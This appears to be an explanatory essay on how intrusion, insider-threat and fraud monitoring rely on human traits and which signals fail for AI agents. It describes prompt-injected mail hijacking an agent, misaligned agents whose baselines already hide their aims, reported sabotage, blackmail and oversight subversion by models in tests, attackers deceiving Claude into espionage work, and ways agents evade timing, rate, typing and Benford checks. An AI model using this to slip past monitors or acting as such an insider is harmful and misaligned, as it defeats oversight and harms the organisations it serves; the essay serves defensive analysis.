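# Which monitoring assumptions about human adversaries fail for AI agents

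## What monitoring looks for and why it was built around people

Organisations monitor their computer systems to catch people who break in, steal or sabotage. Intrusion detection looks for attackers on networks and machines. Insider-threat programs look for harm by people with authorised access, and fraud analytics looks for dishonest payments and claims. Analysts in all these fields read telemetry, the activity records produced by networks, computers and applications. They search it for signals, which are observable facts they treat as evidence of harmful activity.

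Many of those signals exist only because the culprit is human. People sleep, mistype, resent their bosses, line up their next job and worry about prison. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to take actions over many steps with limited human direction. It has few of these human traits, and it can do ordinary office work as well as hostile work. Only some of the signals will still work on AI agents, and identifying them requires knowing which human trait produced each one.

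### Three alerts

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of violations, or imminent violations, of security policy. A typical alert goes off when an accountant's login, unused at night for two years, opens a session at three in the morning. The alert depends on the fact that people sleep, since the accountant is presumably in bed and somebody else may be using the password.

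In *Insider Threat Control*, Hanley and Montelibano (2011) published the full query for an alert meant to catch insiders who steal data before they leave. They drew on a database of more than 600 insider crimes at the CERT Insider Threat Center, part of Carnegie Mellon University. In 86 of those cases the insider stole intellectual property, and many of these insiders took at least some of it within the 30 days before they left the organisation. The query therefore starts from the company's directory and finds accounts that administrators have just disabled. It turns each account name into an email address, then searches the previous 30 days of mail for messages to outside recipients that add up to more than 50,000 bytes in a day, a threshold that Hanley and Montelibano call "somewhat arbitrary". The alert works because employees have careers, so they usually know that they are leaving, and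 a customer list is worth something in their next job.

Fraud was the largest category in the same database, with 238 cases compared with 134 of sabotage. A familiar payment-card fraud alert fires when a card is used in a shop in Leeds and forty minutes later in a shop in Madrid, because a cardholder can be in only one place at a time and can't travel that fast. *Host-Based Intrusion Detection* (Vigna and Kruegel, 2005) describes a web version of this check. The monitor records which network address first uses a session cookie, the token that keeps a visitor logged in, and raises an alarm when a different client presents the same cookie.

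Government programs look further into employees' lives. In the White House's *National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* (2012), President Obama told agencies to "deter, detect, and mitigate actions by employees" who may threaten national security. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024) advises agencies to bring human resources, law enforcement and counterintelligence staff together with computer-security staff, because each office holds information about employees' background and conduct. Most of this information has no counterpart for a language model. Monitoring is also designed to deter. Scarfone and Mell count deterrence among the uses of intrusion detection, since people who know they are being monitored may break fewer rules for fear of detection.

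### Denning's model

Much of the field builds on *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, then a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International. She started from the hypothesis that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so security violations should show up as abnormal patterns in its records.

In her model, subjects start activity and objects, such as files, programs and devices, receive it. Each action produces an audit record with six fields: the subject, the action, the object, any exception the system raised, the resources used and the time. In her example, a user named Smith tries to copy a game into a library where he has no permission to write. The command produces one record for running the copy program, one for reading the game and one for the attempted write, which includes the exception.

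A profile summarises how a subject usually behaves towards an object. It tracks a quantity, which may be the number of events in a period, the time between two events, or the amount of a resource the subject consumed. As new audit records arrive, rules update the profiles and compare the new behaviour with the old. If the two differ too much, the rules generate an anomaly record and can alert a security officer.

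How wide is too wide? One of Denning's tests needs only the mean *m* and the standard deviation *s* of past observations. It flags a new value *x* when

|*x* − *m*| > *d* × *s*

for some chosen *d*. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/*d*² of values can lie that far from the mean, whatever the shape of the distribution. With *d* = 4 the ceiling is one in sixteen, or 6.25%, and in practice the share is usually much smaller. Suppose an account reads 20 files an hour on average with a standard deviation of 5 (invented figures). The alarm then sounds above 40. The ceiling on false alarms holds only while the account's owner goes on working as before.

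This mathematics doesn't require a human subject, and Denning allowed for subjects that are processes acting on a user's behalf. The assumption of a human user came from what she suggested profiling, which included how often a user logs in at each hour and on each day of the week, from where, and with how many password failures. She expected the profile of login hours to be especially useful against a masquerader, someone who uses another person's account while its owner is away. The accountant's alert relies on the same kind of profile, which only helps here if the account's owner is away at some hours.

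### Known patterns, departures from normal, forbidden actions

Denning's profiles detect departures from normal. Two other approaches grew up beside them, and the three lean on human traits to very different degrees.

Detection by known pattern compares events with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. Scarfone and Mell describe a malicious email with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called freepics.exe. An attacker who renames the file freepics2.exe gets past a signature that matches only the old name. They also point out that simple signature matching checks one packet or log entry at a time, so it misses an attack made of several innocent-looking steps. More elaborate systems can track a sequence of steps. Vigna and Kruegel describe a signature for an attack in which an intruder writes a file of trusted hosts into another user's home directory, and the login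 program later reads that file and lets the intruder in without a password. The monitor raises an alarm only after it detects the whole sequence.

Signatures don't model a person, but they work better because human attackers reuse tools, since writing new ones takes time and skill. Vigna and Kruegel observe that a determined attacker on a web application can work slowly enough to stay under a frequency threshold, but most tools that less skilled intruders use rely on brute force rather than stealth. It is unclear how far these patterns hold for an agent that can rewrite its tools with little effort and wait without getting bored.

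Denning's approach is to detect departures from normal behaviour. The software monitors an account for a training period, typically days and sometimes weeks, and builds a baseline, a statistical picture of the account's normal behaviour. Products called user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA) do this for machines as well as people, as Microsoft explains in *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* A baseline can expose an attack nobody has seen before, but it also produces false positives, which are alerts about harmless activity. Scarfone and Mell give the example of a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If it didn't run during the training period, it will look like an attack when it does. They also warn that an attacker can increase malicious activity so slowly that a self-adjusting baseline treats it as normal.

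Human limits matter most when a monitor's baseline describes people, and less when it describes programs. Vigna and Kruegel describe a monitor that learns the usual length of the file names a program passes to the operating system. These names rarely exceed a hundred characters, but an attack that injects code through a file name may need several hundred. The name would be just as long whether a person or a language model sent it.

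Specification-based detection looks for forbidden actions without a learning phase. Someone writes a policy in advance for what a program or user may do, and the monitor checks each action against it. Vigna and Kruegel's examples include Janus, which intercepts every request a program makes to the operating system and checks it against a manually written specification. Scarfone and Mell's "stateful protocol analysis" is similar. For example, a client that has not yet logged in to a file server should issue only a few commands, such as asking for help or giving a username, and most others are suspicious at that stage.

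Sekar, Gupta and colleagues report in *Specification-based Anomaly Detection* that specification-based detection produces few false alarms but catches fewer novel attacks than anomaly detection, especially network probing and denial-of-service attacks. Vigna and Kruegel add that a complete and accurate policy is hard to write for realistic applications. Of the three approaches, specification-based detection depends least on who is acting, which makes it the obvious candidate for monitoring AI agents. A major weakness is that it misses harmful combinations of permitted actions unless someone has written a rule against them. For example, an employee who emails out the customer list in his last week may have been allowed both to open the list and to send email.

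### Attacker-run, hijacked and misaligned agents

The phrase "AI adversary" covers situations that have little in common from the monitor's side.

An attacker-run agent is an AI agent that an outside attacker uses to break into other people's systems. The victim can see the same traces any outsider would leave, such as network traffic, login attempts and, once the agent is in, the commands it runs and the files it touches. The agent's instructions and written reasoning (the text a model produces while working out what to do) stay on the attacker's side. If the attacker rents the model from a company, that company may be able to read them, but no defender can if the attacker runs a downloaded model on his own hardware. The victim often will not know whether the intruder was a model or a person.

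A hijacked agent is an organisation's own agent that follows hostile instructions planted in what it reads or in its set-up. If a company lets an agent handle its mail, for example, a message might arrive with a line telling the agent to forward the customer list. The agent's login and permissions are genuine, and sending mail is its routine work. But the company runs the harness, the software that gives the model tools and instructions and runs its actions, so the company can log every tool call and keep whatever written reasoning the model's supplier exposes. If the company also keeps everything the agent read, that record will contain the planted line.

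A misaligned agent is an organisation's own agent that pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. The company can have all the same logs, but they contain no planted line to find. The agent's behaviour may not change either. The hijacked agent worked normally until it read the message, whereas a misaligned one may have had its aims since it was installed, in which case its baseline already reflects them. Scarfone and Mell describe the general version of this as a common problem: malicious activity that occurs while the software is building a profile becomes part of what it treats as normal.

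Hijacked and misaligned AI agents are both insiders if the term covers any agent with authorised access, not only people. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue for this broader definition in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, although most of the official definitions they examined still refer to "a person" or "personnel". Their central claim is that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff. They list behaviours that researchers have observed in tests, including sabotage, blackmail, covert attempts to gain extra privileges and attempts to subvert oversight, but caution that a model that does these things in an adversarial test will not necessarily do them in deployment.

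A misaligned AI agent seems comparable to a malicious insider in its access and the damage it could do, but the two don't necessarily leave the same traces. An agent could delete the same backups as a disgruntled administrator, but it has no disciplinary record and doesn't sleep.

### What a signal is worth

The value of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears in harmful activity divided by how often it appears in normal activity:

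likelihood ratio = P(signal | harm) / P(signal | normal)

A signal with a likelihood ratio of 12 multiplies the odds of harm by 12, while a signal with a ratio of 1 carries no information. Whether the result is worth an analyst's time also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all activity that is harmful.

In a hypothetical example, night-time activity occurs in 60% of thefts and 5% of normal sessions, so the ratio is 60/5 = 12. If the organisation then gives routine work to agents that run at all hours, night activity in normal sessions might rise to 60%. The ratio would fall to 60/60 = 1, even though thieves had not changed their behaviour. The signal can also fail if thieves switch to agents and tell them to keep office hours. Night activity in thefts might then drop to 5%, and with normal sessions still at 5%, the ratio would again be 1.

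| Invented scenario | Night activity in thefts | Night activity in normal sessions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all the work | 60% | 5% | 12 |
| Agents run a tenth of normal sessions | 60% | 10.5% | 5.7 |
| Normal night activity rises to 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Thieves' agents keep office hours | 5% | 5% | 1 |

The row in which agents run a tenth of normal sessions assumes that 60% of agent sessions involve night activity, while the rate for human sessions stays at 5%. The normal rate is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%. A fairly small number of harmless agents reduces the signal's value by more than half, because night activity was rare in normal sessions before. If both changes happen at once, the ratio falls below 1, and night activity becomes weak evidence of innocence.

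Real ratios are hard to find. A database of insider crimes can suggest how often thieves sent large emails before leaving, though only for thieves who were caught. It doesn't show how many honest leavers email their own payslips and photographs home. Hanley and Montelibano don't give that figure, but they evidently expected it to be high across a whole company, since they warn that running their signatures on every user would produce many false positives. They had the organisation identify departing employees first and run the query only on them.

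Changing the comparison group can also restore a signal that harmless agents have spoiled. If a monitor can tell agent accounts from human ones, it can score them separately, and the ratio for human accounts returns to 12. This doesn't help when the harmful agent no longer produces the signal. An attacker's agent that works through a stolen employee account from nine to five isn't counted in the numerator, and changing the comparison group affects only the denominator.

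## Working hours, speed and typing

Monitors rely on human habits and limits in other ways besides flagging night logins. Investigators treat an intruder's working hours as a clue to where he lives. Banks and websites limit how many actions one card or account may take in a short time, partly because a person can take only so many. Bot detectors analyze typing and mouse movement to check that a person is present. AI agents weaken all of these signals, but not always by being faster than people. In one recent experiment, they waited longer between requests.

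### Office hours in Shanghai

The best-known case of attribution by the clock began with *APT1*, a 2013 report by the American security company Mandiant, which traced a long-running espionage group to a Chinese army unit in Shanghai. The group's operators hid their origin by logging in to intermediate computers and attacking from there. Between January 2011 and January 2013, Mandiant confirmed 1,905 of these logins made through Remote Desktop, a program for viewing and controlling a distant computer. The logins came from 832 internet addresses, 817 of them Chinese, and in 97% of the sessions the operator's keyboard was set to simplified Chinese.

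Mandiant left the login times out of that report. FireEye, which had since bought the company, published them in May 2014, after the US Justice Department indicted five members of the unit. Security Affairs' *FireEye-Mandiant data confirms DOJ's Findings on APT1* reports that, in China Standard Time, 97.5% of the logins fell on weekdays, and 75% fell either between 8am and noon or between 2pm and 6pm. If the logins had been spread evenly over the week, 71% would have fallen on weekdays and 33% in those eight hours. Only 1.2% came between midnight and 7am.

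The lunch break is the best clue to where the operators worked. Several countries share China's time zone, so an 8am start would also fit an office in Perth or Manila. But Chinese government offices traditionally close for two hours at noon, and the operators seem to have done the same. The Justice Department found this pattern in separate data from 2008 to 2013 on when the group changed the internet addresses behind its domain names. Those changes peaked at about 8am, dropped for two hours at lunchtime and picked up again from 2pm to 6pm.

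FireEye allowed that the group might have been "intentionally going to painstaking lengths" to look Chinese, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *FireEye Backs Washington with New APT1 Data Linking Attacks to China*. To fake the pattern, a team in another part of the world would have had to keep Shanghai office hours, including lunch breaks, for two years. FireEye preferred the simpler explanation that the group was in China.

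Researchers disagree about how reliable such evidence is. *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution* (2024) rates time-zone analysis as circumstantial and easy for attackers to misrepresent. *Reddit's Globalization over Twenty Years* (2026), which infers the time zone of online communities from hourly activity counts alone, describes such signals as difficult to counterfeit. Both can be right, because one intruder can easily shift a few logins, whereas thousands of people posting over many years could hardly coordinate a false daily schedule. APT1 fell between these cases, and investigators of such groups rarely rely on hours alone. An analysis published by Google Cloud places another group, APT40, around China Standard Time, but also cites where the group registered its domains and the language settings of its computers.

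Working hours are much less useful for noticing that someone has taken over an account. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (2019) examines 180 incidents in which attackers used a hijacked work account to send deceptive emails. Of the 165 incidents where the account had recent legitimate mail for comparison, only 18 fell completely outside the owner's usual hours. In the other 147, the hour looked like a random draw from the owner's history. An alert like the accountant's would therefore have missed most of these human attackers.

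### GTG-1002 and agents that work unattended

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected an espionage campaign that relied on its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, which included scanning networks, writing attack code, trying stolen passwords and sorting stolen data.

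People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as launching an exploit or using stolen credentials to move deeper into a network. In a shorter account of the campaign, Anthropic estimates "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign. In the full report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, preparing an exploit and exploring the system behind it, while the operator needed two to ten minutes to review the findings and approve the attack. Extracting and sorting a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

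An analysis like FireEye's would have little data here. Even if each of the 30 targets counts as a full campaign, with six decisions each, there would be at most 180 human timestamps, compared with 1,905 logins for APT1. A victim also can't observe those decisions directly. At best, its logs might show a pause between the scanning and the break-in, while the agent waited for an operator who was asleep or at lunch. But agents also pause when a program crashes or they reach a usage limit. Anthropic, however, could time the operators' instructions because they reached its own service.

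Later cases show longer stretches of unattended work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted roughly fifty organisations, ran systems that kept collecting information and looking for software weaknesses while the operators were away. Thirteen of its agents ran on a schedule, downloading material from websites, including public US military pages. Two of the operators were undergraduates, so a few people working part-time can now leave traces at every hour of the day. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage with no human involvement.

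Criminals used agents in the same way. An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and warns that they aren't typical misuse, so they don't show how common round-the-clock attacks are. It also found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. These operations therefore still partly follow human schedules, though mostly in ways the victims can't see.

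Agents also make working hours easy to fake. A human team would have had to work Shanghai hours to imitate APT1, but an attacker can schedule an agent for any office day in any time zone, with a two-hour break at noon. Regular hours in an agent's activity are therefore weak evidence of where its operator lives. They are even weaker evidence if the agent was hijacked, because it acts on the planted instruction whenever it reads it. If the company has its agent process mail at 6am, the theft may start then, wherever the attacker is.

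### Limits on actions per minute

A rate limit counts events that share an identifier, such as an internet address or account name, and blocks or flags further events once the count in a set period passes a threshold. Payment companies call their version a velocity check. For example, a bank might question a card after five purchases in ten minutes, or a shop might block a device that tries eight different cards in an hour. The bank's check relies on the time people need to choose things and pay for them. The shop's check can catch a thief who has a list of stolen card numbers and must test them to find out which still work.

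A known weakness of these checks is that they apply to each identifier separately. If a limit allows *N* actions per identifier per period, someone with *K* identifiers can take *K* × *N* actions without crossing it. At five purchases per card per hour, 200 stolen cards allow 1,000 purchases an hour. Counting by device or delivery address as well makes this harder, unless the attacker has many of those too. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's 2026 report, used home internet connections and separate browser profiles for automated sign-ups at exchanges and marketplaces, and kept the accounts for later use.

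Slowing down is another old way to get around a limit, and any script can do it. Agents add the ability to do slow work that requires judgement. A person who reads one internal document an hour for three weeks, deciding each time what to open next, has to stay interested throughout. An agent can do the same work without anyone at the keyboard, and its activity doesn't look busy in any single hour.

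GTG-1002 made no such effort to be slow. At its peak the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, which Anthropic describes as a speed human hackers could not match. (The company first wrote "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this the next day.) A sustained rate like this is good evidence of automation, but Anthropic could see only the use of Claude, which combined the work of many agents on many targets. If the total was three operations a second, spread evenly over 30 targets, each target would have received one every ten seconds, which a person could manage. The real traffic was surely less even, and a single command can start a scanning tool that sends thousands of packets. Still, a single victim may see activity at an ordinary rate even when the total visible to the model company looks too fast for a human.

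The 2026 cases have the same feature. GTG-50020 attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, or about one every three hours, by repeating a single successful method with small changes. That pace is remarkable for a small operation, but each company saw only the attack on itself. A ShinyHunters affiliate went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. A skilled person might sometimes work that fast, so an alarm set to detect speeds impossible for humans might never go off, even though three hours leaves defenders little time to respond.

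Harmless agents, by contrast, can trigger false alarms. A customer who asks an agent to compare prices in forty shops and buy the six cheapest items may cross a velocity limit without doing anything wrong. If the bank raises the limit to accommodate such customers, thieves can use the higher limit too. Even when a rate limit no longer helps detect fraud, it still restricts losses. A cap of five transfers an hour on an account applies whether a thief, a script or an agent is making them.

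### Agents that are slower than people

One agent on one web page can be rather slow, because the harness has to send the state of the page to a language model and wait for an answer before the next step. People believe agents are always fast because they look at the agents' combined work.

In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) measured this on a test shopping site. Twelve people each shopped for Wi-Fi adapters, a USB drive and wireless mice, doing each task twice. Scripted bots, which follow fixed rules and don't consult a model, did the same tasks in six configurations, and AI agents did them in three. The people, bots and agents made 720 visits in total.

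| | People | Scripted bots | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 72 | 432 | 216 |
| Median requests per visit | 14 | 9 | 10.5 |
| Median gap between requests | 586 ms | 395 ms | 3,220 ms |
| Median time from first to last request | 39.4 s | 4.4 s | 43.6 s |

The agents' median gap was more than five times as long as people's and eight times as long as bots'. A rule that treats short gaps as a sign of automation would have flagged the bots but passed the agents as slow human shoppers.

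The median gap between requests exaggerates the difference between agents and people, though. The typical agent visit was only about 10% longer than the typical human one, measured from first request to last. The people made about 14 requests in 39 seconds, an average of one every three seconds, yet their median gap was under 0.6 seconds. Their requests must have come in clusters separated by long pauses, probably because one click can set off several requests and people then stop to read. A monitor that compares median gaps is therefore partly measuring how pages load. Xu and Li consider these timing patterns unreliable indicators because they are easy to alter.

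The pattern of gaps between commands might be more informative than their length. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) expected agents to alternate between pauses of more than a second, while the model plans, and bursts of commands less than a second apart. That rhythm is specific to the current generation of software, and a faster model would shorten the pauses.

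None of this contradicts the GTG-1002 figures. At one request every 3.2 seconds, an agent makes about 0.3 requests a second, so ten agents working in parallel make about three a second. People can work in parallel too, but each has to be recruited and paid. Speed is therefore a poor way to tell agents from people when a monitor examines one session at a time. It works better when a defender can link many sessions to one operator, which attackers try to prevent by spreading sessions across different accounts and addresses.

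### Typing and mouse movement

*Introducing Precursor*, a July 2026 announcement by Elmore and Wolters of the internet company Cloudflare, describes physical signs that a person is using a mouse or keyboard. A mouse movement tends to follow an arc because the wrist pivots. Even a steady hand trembles slightly, and there is a delay between seeing a checkbox and clicking it. People also type with an irregular rhythm. Simple automation moves the pointer in straight lines or perfect curves, and adding random noise doesn't reproduce the way a real hand overshoots and corrects itself.

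In *FP-Agent* (May 2026), Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested how well such traces identify current agents. They built a website that recorded visitors' actions during three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Seven AI agents that operate web browsers each made 1,000 attempts, divided among the tasks. They included OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. For comparison, 56 students did each task three times on their own computers.

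The agents typed very differently from people. ChatGPT Agent and two others pasted their text, and Claude normally changed the contents of a field without pressing any keys. Among those that pressed keys, the average delay between keystrokes was 9.5 milliseconds for Skyvern, 5.3 for Browser Use and 1.4 for Manus. A person typing 60 words a minute, at five characters a word, presses a key every 200 milliseconds. The students' delays were far longer than any agent's and varied much more, and the students often pressed one key before releasing the last. Their mouse pointers moved across the page, while the agents' pointers jumped directly to where they clicked next.

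Wang and colleagues then trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, to sort sessions into eight groups, one for each of the seven agents and one for people. They tried it with browser features, such as screen size and installed fonts, and with behavioural features from typing, scrolling and mouse movement. They report F1 scores, which combine how often the classifier's labels were right with what share of each group's sessions it found. A perfect score is 1.

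| Features | F1 on familiar tasks | Lowest F1 on a task left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Browser | 0.82 | not tested |
| Behavioural | 0.999 | 0.63 |
| Both | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Browser features did worse partly because several agents ran in the same browser on the same machine and looked identical. Behaviour separated the groups almost perfectly, but only on the kinds of tasks used to train the classifier. When the researchers trained it on shopping and forum sessions and tested it on flight bookings, the behavioural score fell to 0.63. Some of those errors may have confused one agent with another, which matters less if a website's operator only wants to detect whether a visitor is human. The high combined score may also overstate performance in ordinary traffic, because the students used their own computers while the agents mostly ran on a few test machines or in company data centres,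 which made the groups easier to separate by browser features. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people and agents may well share browser fingerprints in practice.

The same team compared FP-Agent with two controls in Cloudflare's free service that block AI bots. FP-Agent detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus and let the other six finish their tasks. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, which is probably why it was blocked. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Cloudflare, since FP-Agent had trained on labelled sessions from the same seven agents and the researchers didn't test Cloudflare's paid products. Precursor, the system that Elmore and Wolters describe, came out two months later as part of the paid service. It tracks mouse and keyboard rhythm throughout a visit instead of checking once at the login page. Elmore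 and Wolters give no error rates, so it is hard to know how much it narrows the gap with FP-Agent.

One problem is that older detectors can only classify a session as human or bot. Choudhary and colleagues recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser and tested classifiers of this kind on them. One type classified 39% of the agent sessions as human, and another classified 35% as human. After the researchers added a third category for agents, their models identified every agent session in the test data. However, the human examples came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, while the agents filled in forms and read articles. The models may therefore have relied partly on differences between the tasks.

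Choudhary and colleagues also found that their detector was picking up Playwright, the program through which Claude controlled the browser, rather than anything about how an agent reasons. Playwright doesn't produce the continuous stream of pointer movements that a physical mouse does. The detector kept working even when the agent's sessions replayed recorded human mouse paths, because the software delivered them in the same artificial way. But a signal that comes from one control program may vanish when an agent uses a different one.

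The typing signals look fragile for a similar reason. Skyvern's 10-millisecond delay between keys is just a number in its source code. One sentence in the forum task's instructions, telling agents to type and not to paste, was enough to make Claude switch to keystrokes, which changed one of the features the classifier used. Neither program was trying to hide, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race as agents become more human-like. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (2026) that by November 2026 FP-Agent's released classifier accepted agents that imitate human input, although timing between actions remained a possible signal.

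Many harmful agents also never fill in a form or move a mouse pointer. GTG-1002's agents did much of their work by running commands on remote machines and querying databases. Keystroke timing could expose an agent that takes over an employee's browser session, but there are no keystrokes to time when a program sends commands directly.

### Harmful agents and harmless agents

Even with a detector that never confused agents with people, an online shop would still need to know whether an agent's visit is more likely to be fraudulent than a person's. As with night logins, that depends on how much honest work agents do. In an invented example where agents make 40% of fraudulent purchases, the likelihood ratio is 20 if they make 2% of honest purchases, but only about 1.3 if they make 30%.

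Something like this change is already under way. Wang and colleagues designed FP-Agent to detect agents regardless of intent, and their study used the sort of errands people give to agents, involving flights and shopping baskets. Xu and Li note that the payment companies Stripe and PayPal and the shopping platform Shopify offer connections made for agents. They propose reversing the usual test, so that a visitor is admitted because a language model is taking part. On their 100 questions about facts buried in long reports, eight language models answered 96.5% correctly, while two simple scripts managed 21% and 4%. The test could protect a service from floods of easily produced junk, since each answer uses some of the sender's computing time. It wouldn't stop a malicious agent, as Xu and Li acknowledge, just as a CAPTCHA doesn't stop a malicious person.

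The test is close to useless for an organisation's own agents, because the organisation installed them and already knows they are agents. A hijacked agent fills in forms the same way before and after it reads the planted instruction, because the same harness produces the keystrokes. A misaligned agent has no reason to type differently either.

The test is most useful on accounts that only a person should use. If the accountant's employer forbids staff to hand their logins to software, keystrokes one millisecond apart in her session mean that somebody has broken a rule and perhaps stolen her password. If she is allowed to let a browser agent work under her name, the same keystrokes could come from the agent processing invoices. Separate accounts for agents would preserve much of the signal, as long as staff run their agents on those accounts.

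## Mistakes, invented figures and recognisable style

People can give themselves away as easily by what they type as by how they type it. In February 2016, thieves with access to Bangladesh Bank's systems ordered transfers of almost a billion dollars from its account in New York. In one order, for $20 million to a supposed foundation in Sri Lanka, they misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". Reuters reported a month later that a bank handling the payment had stopped to ask about it. Investigators also look for habits, such as reused nicknames, and for signs of an intruder's skill. Fraud examiners look for invented figures, which people are bad at making realistic. AI agents avoid many of these mistakes but make others, and copies of one model tend to act and write alike.

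### Slips and habits

A spelling mistake is usually weak evidence, because honest clerks make them too, but a reused name can be much stronger. In its 2013 report on APT1, Mandiant tracked one operator by the nickname UglyGorilla, which he used on a Chinese military web forum in 2004 and later in domain registrations and malware. Hardly anyone else would have picked that name, so each reappearance tied more activity to him. People reuse names, passwords and tools because inventing and remembering new ones takes effort.

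An agent removes most of that effort. It can spell "foundation" and invent a new identity for every account. But its operator can still be careless. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) mentions a campaign in which the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. The security company Palo Alto Networks learned from these that the attacks used the model DeepSeek and a harness called Hermes Agent. Defenders can't count on such mistakes, and an operator who gives an agent a handful of instructions has fewer chances to make one than an operator who types every command.

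### A first-digit test on expense claims

People who make up a list of amounts tend to spread the first digits fairly evenly, since no digit seems more natural than another. Real amounts are often lopsided: in many collections of them, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d*:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

*On the authenticity of COVID-19 case figures* explains the pattern through steady growth. For example, a sum growing by 10% a year takes 7.3 years to go from £100 to £200, but only 1.1 years to go from £900 to £1,000. Growing from £100 to £1,000 takes 24.2 years, so the sum begins with 1 for about 30% of that time and with 9 for less than 5%.

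Expense claims don't grow like this. But figures also tend to follow Benford's law if they come from multiplying several independent quantities and span several powers of ten, according to *Does human speech follow Benford's Law?* (2022). A travel claim might be a nightly rate multiplied by the number of nights and the number of staff, and the same employee may claim £4 for a coffee and £2,000 for a flight.

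Tests based on Benford's law catch fraudsters mainly because few of them know the law. *A Generalized Benford Framework for Threat Identification in Counter-Intelligence* (2025) notes that the pattern surprises most people who try to fabricate data. *Significant Digits* (2023), a study of fraud in cryptocurrency records, says that fraudsters tend to use each digit about equally often. Fraud examiners use Benford's law on expense reports, and the ACFE Pacific Northwest Chapter, a branch of their professional association, recommends ChatGPT as a quick way to apply it.

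Suppose an employee has submitted 200 claims, with these invented figures:

| First digit | Benford share | Expected claims | Actual claims | (Actual − expected)² / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 60.2 | 38 | 8.19 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.2 | 30 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25.0 | 27 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 19.4 | 24 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 15.8 | 25 | 5.36 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 13.4 | 18 | 1.58 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 11.6 | 16 | 1.67 |
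| 8 | 5.1% | 10.2 | 13 | 0.77 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 9.2 | 9 | 0.00 |

The last column adds up to about 19.6, the chi-squared statistic. If honest claims follow Benford's law, chance alone produces a total above 15.5 about one time in twenty, and a total of 19.6 or more about one time in eighty. Most of this employee's total comes from too few claims beginning with 1 and too many beginning with 5.

In a company with 1,000 honest employees, about 12 would score this high by chance, so the score doesn't make the odds of fraud eighty to one. The extra fives may also have an innocent explanation. If the company reimburses dinners up to £60, honest claims will bunch in the fifties, and Benford's law won't describe normal claims.

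Testing figures against Benford's law is invalid when they depend on a limit, a fixed price or a numbering scheme. *Significant Digits* lists telephone numbers and the rounded last digits of pathology results among the exceptions. The test is also invalid for figures in a narrow range, such as adult heights in centimetres, nearly all of which begin with 1. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of ways to find anomalies in psychology data, describes the law as applying to continuous quantities on a scale with a true zero. The sample also has to be large enough. Among 20 claims, the law predicts fewer than one that begins with 9, which is too few for a chi-squared test.

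### Figures from programs and language models

Fraudsters could beat this test before language models existed. *Significant Digits* mentions some sophisticated cases in which the illegal transactions had the right first digits and failed only on the second digits. *Double-Crossing Benford's Law* (2021) presents accounting entries, generated by a program, that pass three common versions of the test.

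Such a program can be one line long. It picks a number *U* uniformly at random between 1 and 3 and claims 10 to the power *U* pounds, which gives amounts between £10 and £1,000. The first digit is *d* whenever the fractional part of *U* lies between log₁₀(*d*) and log₁₀(*d* + 1). That interval has width log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so *d* comes first in exactly the share of claims that Benford's law predicts. The later digits also follow the law. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) proposes tests for customs traders who know Benford's law and imitate it, but presents the results as grounds for closer checks, not as proof of fabrication.

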